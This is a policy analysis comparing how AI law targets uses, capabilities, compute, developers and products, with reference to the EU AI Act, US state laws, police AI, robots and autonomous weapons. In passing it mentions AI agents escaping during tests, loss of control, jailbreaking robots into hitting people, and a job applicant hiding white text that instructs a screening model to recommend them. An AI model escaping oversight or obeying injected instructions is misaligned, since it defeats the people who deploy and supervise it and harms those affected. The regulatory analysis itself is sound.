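| Case | Kind of system | Measured change | Strength of evidence |
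|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in the US, 1990–2007 | Machines with little or no AI | 0.39 points less employment locally for each robot per thousand workers | Strong for local effects, moderate for the national total |
| Translated eBay listings | Specialised AI | Exports up 17.5% | Moderate, and limited to one website |
| Young American workers | Probably general-purpose models | Employment in exposed jobs 19% below that of peers | Moderate for the gap, weaker for AI as the cause |
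| Young French workers | Probably general-purpose models | Permanent hires down 28% in exposed jobs, 7.5% in the least exposed | Moderate for hiring, weak for total jobs |
| Call centres worldwide | Probably general-purpose models | Employment 5.3% below its peak | Moderate for the decline, weak for its cause |
| Recorded software flaws | General-purpose models | More than doubled in a year | Strong for discovery, weak for harm |
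| Piloted drones in Ukraine | Cheap hardware and human pilots | Most of the 60–70% of Russian equipment losses due to small drones | Moderate, from wartime estimates |
| Drones that track a target | Specialised AI in a combined system | Success rate up from 10–20% to 70–80% | Weak to moderate, with no controlled trial |

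## What the law can regulate: uses, models or combinations

A legislature deciding what to regulate needs a criterion that officials can check, such as what people use a system for, what its model can do, how much computation went into training it, which company developed it, or how safe the finished product is. Asking which kind of AI is disruptive is not enough, because scripted robots, language models and piloted drones have all changed work or war.

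| Target | Example of a rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Anyone selling a tool for choosing job applicants must test it for bias | Narrow and general tools alike | Harm without a listed use, such as agents escaping during a test |
| Capability | A model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs safeguards | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out |
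| Training compute | Developers must assess any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The largest models, before anyone has tested them | Efficient smaller models, and abilities that other software adds later |
| Developer | AI companies with over $500 million in revenue must publish safety plans | Work inside the company, before there is a product | Small companies and people who have downloaded a model |
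| Finished product | A robot must pass a safety assessment before sale | The model together with its software, sensors and motors | Faults that many different products share |

Compute is the least familiar of these targets and the easiest to measure. A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training algorithm works out how to improve it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ is about 30 times higher, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ is about 300 times higher.

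A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so a regulator can know which models to watch long before anyone can test them. But training compute is a poor measure of what the finished system can do. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two software settings, which left the model's training compute unchanged.

### The European Union's two tracks

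The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both uses and models. Its high-risk rules cover uses. Annex III lists some of these, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An AI system in this second group is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if an outside body must assess the product before sale.

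The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and security. These duties apply whether the AI is narrow or general.

The Act separately regulates general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Their providers must document them and give information to companies that build on them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models as having systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

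Like Google DeepMind's AGI grid, the definition sets no minimum number of tasks that a model must perform to count as general. This matters less in practice, since few would dispute that GPT-6 Astra qualifies. The largest developers can then tell clearly from the compute threshold whether they must prepare for the stricter duties.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament had backed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

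| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

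The EU therefore already regulates the most capable models, while its rules for ordinary hiring and credit tools are still a year away. This timetable resulted from slow preparation, not a change of priorities, but people who think governments neglect present harms in favour of speculative ones could fairly cite it.

The most detailed rules for models are in a 2025 Code of Practice, which explains how providers can assess dangers such as loss of control but binds only the companies that signed it. According to the amendment, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory has complied with the law.

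The new ban on sexual images shows that a law can restrict a capability without defining general AI. A company may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary image generator could therefore break the law even if its maker advertised it for other uses. Developers may still build models capable of making these images, provided the products they sell reliably prevent this use. An inspector can check this by trying to get round the safeguards, without needing to know how much computation went into training the model.

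### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that others can adapt) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer it covers. A large company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay a release, so the law probably relies more on publicity than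 on the fine.

South Korea's law is the closest to the EU's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can fall under the Korean law because it meets a quantitative threshold, because officials designate it or because of how it is used. The government's draft decree of late 2025 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The law requires companies to assess and manage risks, and covers businesses that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

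Because the European threshold is a tenth of the Californian one, a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would face the EU's strictest duties but would not count as a frontier model in California. Neither threshold marks the point where danger begins, so the choice of threshold depends mostly on how many companies an agency can supervise. A low threshold with light duties would be an easy way for regulators to find out which models exist.

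Adding a revenue threshold is useful because it exempts universities and small firms, but revenue is an even weaker indicator of danger than compute. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before selling anything. The main advantage of regulating the developer is that the law can cover activity inside the company. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models. A law about products on the market could easily leave out such use.

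Reporting rules still leave out useful warnings. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU's that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Airline regulators learn much from near misses that they would not learn from crashes alone.

### How twenty governments define general-purpose AI

Most governments have no leading AI developer to regulate. In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues published a study of 20 jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They found 101 documents with rules relevant to general-purpose AI among these jurisdictions' laws, guidance, strategies and bills.

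Only 42 of the documents defined it or an equivalent term. Just over two thirds of their 52 definitions left out generality, the capacity to perform a variety of tasks. Many described "generative AI" by listing what it produces, such as text, images and sound. Such a definition covers a program that can only write birthday card greetings, but it might not cover a robot model that has learned hundreds of skills, because the model's output is movement.

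Non-binding instruments were also more likely than binding ones to define general-purpose AI. Nearly half of them did, whereas 15 of the 20 binding instruments imposed duties without defining it. Only the EU and South Korea used a numerical threshold or official designation. Elsewhere, a company had to judge whether a written description fitted its model.

Some laws can work well without a definition. A law against faking someone's voice to commit fraud, for example, applies to the fraudster whatever software they used. A government needs a definition when it wants to impose a duty on the developer of a model, but few of these governments do. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. Nearly four times as many prohibitions concerned what people do with AI as concerned what a system can do.

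These governments may have good reasons to concentrate on use. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer can achieve more by governing deployment, since they have little power over companies based in the United States. But this focus means that most of the rules in the study take effect only after a model's important properties are fixed. Fewer than one in three of the provisions on assessing systemic risk applied before release.

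Some of the study's criteria came from EU law, so it is unsurprising that only the EU's definitions met all six. Schwab and colleagues chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately and left out military rules, so their percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

### Are general-purpose models a poor target?

A paper written in 2025 argues that the missing definitions are the wrong thing to worry about. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should mostly regulate what AI does and what results from it.

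Wang and colleagues begin their argument with the older, task-specific programs that choose job applicants, borrowers or tenants. These programs all make decisions about people, so the same rules on discrimination and explanation make sense for them. A general-purpose model can make such decisions too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and repair software, which raise separate questions about suitability for children, confidentiality and security. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size. A law aimed at the model therefore ends up regulating size, and they expect the result to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

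They also think tests work less well on general models. An auditor of a loan-scoring program knows what it should predict and which inputs it will receive, and another auditor can repeat the test. An auditor of a general model has to guess what people will ask it to do. The results may also change if a company later fine-tunes the model by training it further on the company's own examples.

Companies can also avoid a rule based on a technical definition by changing their methods. EU law regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. This gave them crops with the traits they wanted, possibly with equal or greater risks. An AI company could similarly stay under a compute threshold by using more efficient training methods.

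Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort, if rules about uses are impractical for the risk in question and the benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms. The risk must also be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. They think biological weapons may justify such rules, because punishing someone after a pandemic would be too late. The conditions also seem to fit AI agents that escape during a test, when there is no use for the law to regulate.

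Their case against compute thresholds is only partly convincing. They worry that a threshold could catch harmless climate models that need a lot of computation. The EU and California avoid this by applying their thresholds only to general-purpose or foundation models. A more serious problem is that dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The EU's power to designate models helps, but officials can use it only on models they know about.

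### The model or its packaging?

When a company puts a general-purpose model inside a product advertised for one purpose, police forces have to decide how to classify the product. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that the classification "must follow the model, not the wrapper". They would treat a whole system as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it.

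A narrow tool can be tested because its developer has to define a correct result. The developer of a face-matching program, for example, has to define a correct match and collect labelled examples, which also lets an auditor calculate how often the program is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for some ethnic groups. But a company can create a tool for summarising witness statements by writing a prompt, without ever deciding what a correct summary is. A summary may mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true.

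Relins and Birks consider human review a weak remedy. An officer looking at a possible face match can add information that the program lacks, but an officer checking a summary for omissions has to read the original statement, which is the work the tool was meant to save. They therefore want police forces to choose narrow tools where these are good enough, and to stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers have tested them on particular police tasks.

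They also argue that a police force cannot easily separate high-stakes uses from low-stakes ones. Summarising an incident report may look like office work, but a supervisor may rely on the summary to decide whether a child is in danger. This is a problem for the EU's high-risk track and for Wang and colleagues' approach, since both depend on someone correctly identifying the use in advance.

But the rule about "any step" is too broad. If a language model only converts dates into a standard format, a simple program can check every result, so treating the whole case-management system as unproven would be excessive. A general-purpose model that must answer "match" or "no match" can also be tested in the same way as a narrow one. It may need extra tests for odd wording and hidden instructions, but its error rate is measurable. Checking can take less time than doing the work. For example, an officer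 can quickly confirm a quotation if the tool shows its source.

The two papers are easier to reconcile than they seem. Wang and colleagues focus mainly on what should bring a system under regulation, while Relins and Birks focus on the evidence needed to show that it is safe to use. A law could base the need for approval on a tool's use, and the tests it must pass on the model inside it. A police summariser would then need approval because of its use, and the model it contains would subject it to tougher tests.

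### Robots under machinery law

A robot's risks depend on its body as well as its model. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) point out that robots controlled by language models inherit the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round safety rules. Someone who jailbreaks a robot may be able to make it hit a person, not just produce dangerous text as a chatbot would. They recommend compulsory testing and certification, clearer liability rules, more safety research, and industry standards that could apply until legislation, which takes longer, is in place.

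They also complained that the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules overlapped in confusing ways. The 2026 amendment dealt with this by moving machinery out of the main high-risk regime, so most of the Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). These requirements must cover risk management, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

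This division of labour makes sense if the new requirements are as strict as the old ones. Machinery inspectors know about crushing forces and emergency stops, and manufacturers will have one set of rules. The inspectors will also have to learn to test a machine that may behave differently when someone rewords an instruction.

The amendment also changed what counts as a safety component. The definition now excludes AI used only for convenience, automation, efficiency or similar purposes, but it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A program that chooses the quickest order for moving boxes would normally fall outside the definition. If the program also decides how fast a heavy robot moves near people, it would be included because its failure could injure someone.

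### Autonomous weapons after the November conference

The AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military purposes, so armed drones need separate rules. Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 member states. The UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. This definition depends on what the weapon does, so it covers weapons that run on a small image-recognition program as well as those that run on a general-purpose model.

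The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to such rules, but the treaty's members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed them. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough and would not accept the word "negotiate".

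The states instead told a group of experts to draft "an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Any government can still block it. The Swiss president of the conference called the decision a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

Even a binding version would probably not cover most of the drones used in Ukraine so far, because people choose the drones' targets. But a software update alone might let a drone that tracks targets choose them too, and an inspector could not see the difference from the outside. Rules for such combinations therefore need to include a definition and give inspectors access to software and records of attacks.

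### RAND's options for civilian robots

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND fear that an attacker could hijack large numbers of robots, so they suggest limiting what civilian robots can do. They borrow a cybersecurity principle called least functionality, which means leaving out any feature that the job does not require. A floor-cleaning robot would have no hands, and a robot that lifts elderly patients might have a limited grip. Manufacturers would have to justify each additional ability, which would favour specialised robots over humanoids.

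They also offer a list of more specific rules that governments could consider:

- banning AGI from robot controllers, which would use narrow AI for navigation and tasks
- banning AGI from building or installing controllers without human approval
- allowing software updates only while a robot is connected by wire to an authorised charging station
- blocking wireless signals except from authorised sources
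- requiring a way to shut each robot down safely from a distance

For the most dangerous combinations they go further, and would ban the sale of armed, generally capable robots with AGI for any civilian purpose.

The rule about charging stations is appealing because it does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. An attacker who could reach the robots only through their chargers would find it harder to take over a million of them at once, although a corrupted official update would still spread. The ban on AGI in controllers is much less useful. AGI has no agreed test, and Figure's Helix 2.5 can control a humanoid's whole body without coming close to AGI. RAND would also allow a narrow controller that an AGI model had created, so the ban would do little to limit where a robot's abilities came from.

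Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, restrictions that would make robots less dangerous without reducing their economic value, because customers pay for the same mobility and dexterity that help an attacker. Companies could design robots that comply with the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, and inspectors could not examine every machine. Wireless restrictions could also prevent a robot from using an online language model to plan its work, unless the law treated the model's developer as an authorised source. Restrictions with these drawbacks are easier to justify for robots in homes and public places than for an arm bolted to a warehouse floor.

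### Three systems under these rules

The premises behind AI law are easier to compare when applied to the same products. Suppose one company sells a narrow program that sorts job applications, another sells subscriptions to a frontier model, and a third puts an adapted general-purpose model into a humanoid warehouse robot.

| Rules | CV-screening classifier | Frontier model by subscription | Warehouse humanoid |
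|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk track | Yes, from December 2027 | Only where someone gives it a high-risk use | Through the machinery rules, by August 2028, if it meets the conditions |
| EU model track | No | Yes, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | The base model's developer, but seldom the robot maker |
| California and New York | No | Yes, if the model or developer is large enough | Only the base model's developer, if large enough |
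| RAND's options | No | Hardly | Yes, though not the ban on AGI in controllers |

Regulating AI by its application works best for a CV-screening classifier. An auditor can run thousands of old applications through the program and compare its mistakes for men and women. Frontier laws would not cover it, since it took very little computation to train and could not cause the kind of catastrophe they address. A government that considered only general AI would therefore leave applicants with only the protection of ordinary discrimination law.

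The EU's rules also leave a gap. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its program before 2 December 2027, it can continue selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives the company a reason to keep an old program unchanged, even if a better one would treat applicants more fairly.

The company might also replace the classifier with a language model and keep the product's name. The same track would apply because the use would be the same, but the old tests would no longer be enough. For example, an applicant could hide white text telling the model to recommend them. Relins and Birks's advice to look past the packaging is most useful in a case like this.

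Regulating applications is hardest with a frontier model, because its developer sells no particular use. An employer can paste fifty CVs into a chat window and ask for the best five. Under the AI Act, a business that gives a general system a high-risk purpose may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, but few managers will know this and no inspector will be monitoring the chat.

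The amended Act requires the original provider to help the new one by supplying documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put such a ban in its terms of service and leave the employer to prove, without the developer's help, that the model is fair. The exemption makes sense for a small company whose customer ignores a warning, but less sense for a developer that knows thousands of its customers ignore the ban.

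The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the American state laws cover dangers that the hiring rules would miss, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Complying with them does not show whether the model ranks applicants fairly. The general-AI position therefore needs rules about uses even for the product it was designed for.

The warehouse humanoid has a body, a specific job and a general-purpose model, so all three positions apply to it. The machinery rules are the natural starting point, but they do not automatically treat the robot as high-risk. It is high-risk only if its AI is a safety component or itself a machine, and the machine is of a type that requires outside assessment. Only listed types require that assessment, including machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. A manufacturer could argue that a separate conventional system stops the robot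 before it hits anyone, and that the general model only decides which box to pick up. That argument may be reasonable for collisions, but the separate system will not detect that the robot has put a heavy box where it will later fall on someone.

The rules for general-purpose models affect the robot only indirectly. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If training the base model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the robot maker could use up to 10²⁵ to adapt it without becoming its provider. An adaptation that took 10²³ operations would be about 0.3% of the original compute, so the maker would have no duties as a model provider.

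The base model may also be too small to trigger the strictest duties. Amazon has run a model with 62 billion parameters on some of its robots. By the formula for training compute, a language model of that size would pass the EU's threshold only if it were trained on about 27 trillion tokens. A robot running a smaller model can still injure someone by dropping a box, so a compute threshold is a poor way to choose robots for inspection.

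Moving machinery into its own regime may have created another gap. The AI Act requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and access it needs, but the Commission does not have to copy that duty into the machinery rules. The robot maker would still receive the basic documentation that every provider of a general-purpose model must give to companies building on it, but it might have no right to the deeper access that a medical device manufacturer could demand.

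Responsibility for an accident would also be difficult to settle. Courts are used to separating a faulty part from the product around it, but Wang and colleagues explain that this is much harder with a fine-tuned model, because further training changes the component itself. If the robot misunderstood an instruction, experts would have to work out whether the fault came from the original training, the fine-tuning or the software that passed the instruction on.

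If several robot makers have adapted the same base model, a fault in that model could cause accidents in otherwise unrelated warehouses. A machinery authority can take a dangerous robot off the market, and the EU's AI Office can question the model's developer. The two would have to notice that they were investigating the same fault before they could stop the accidents.
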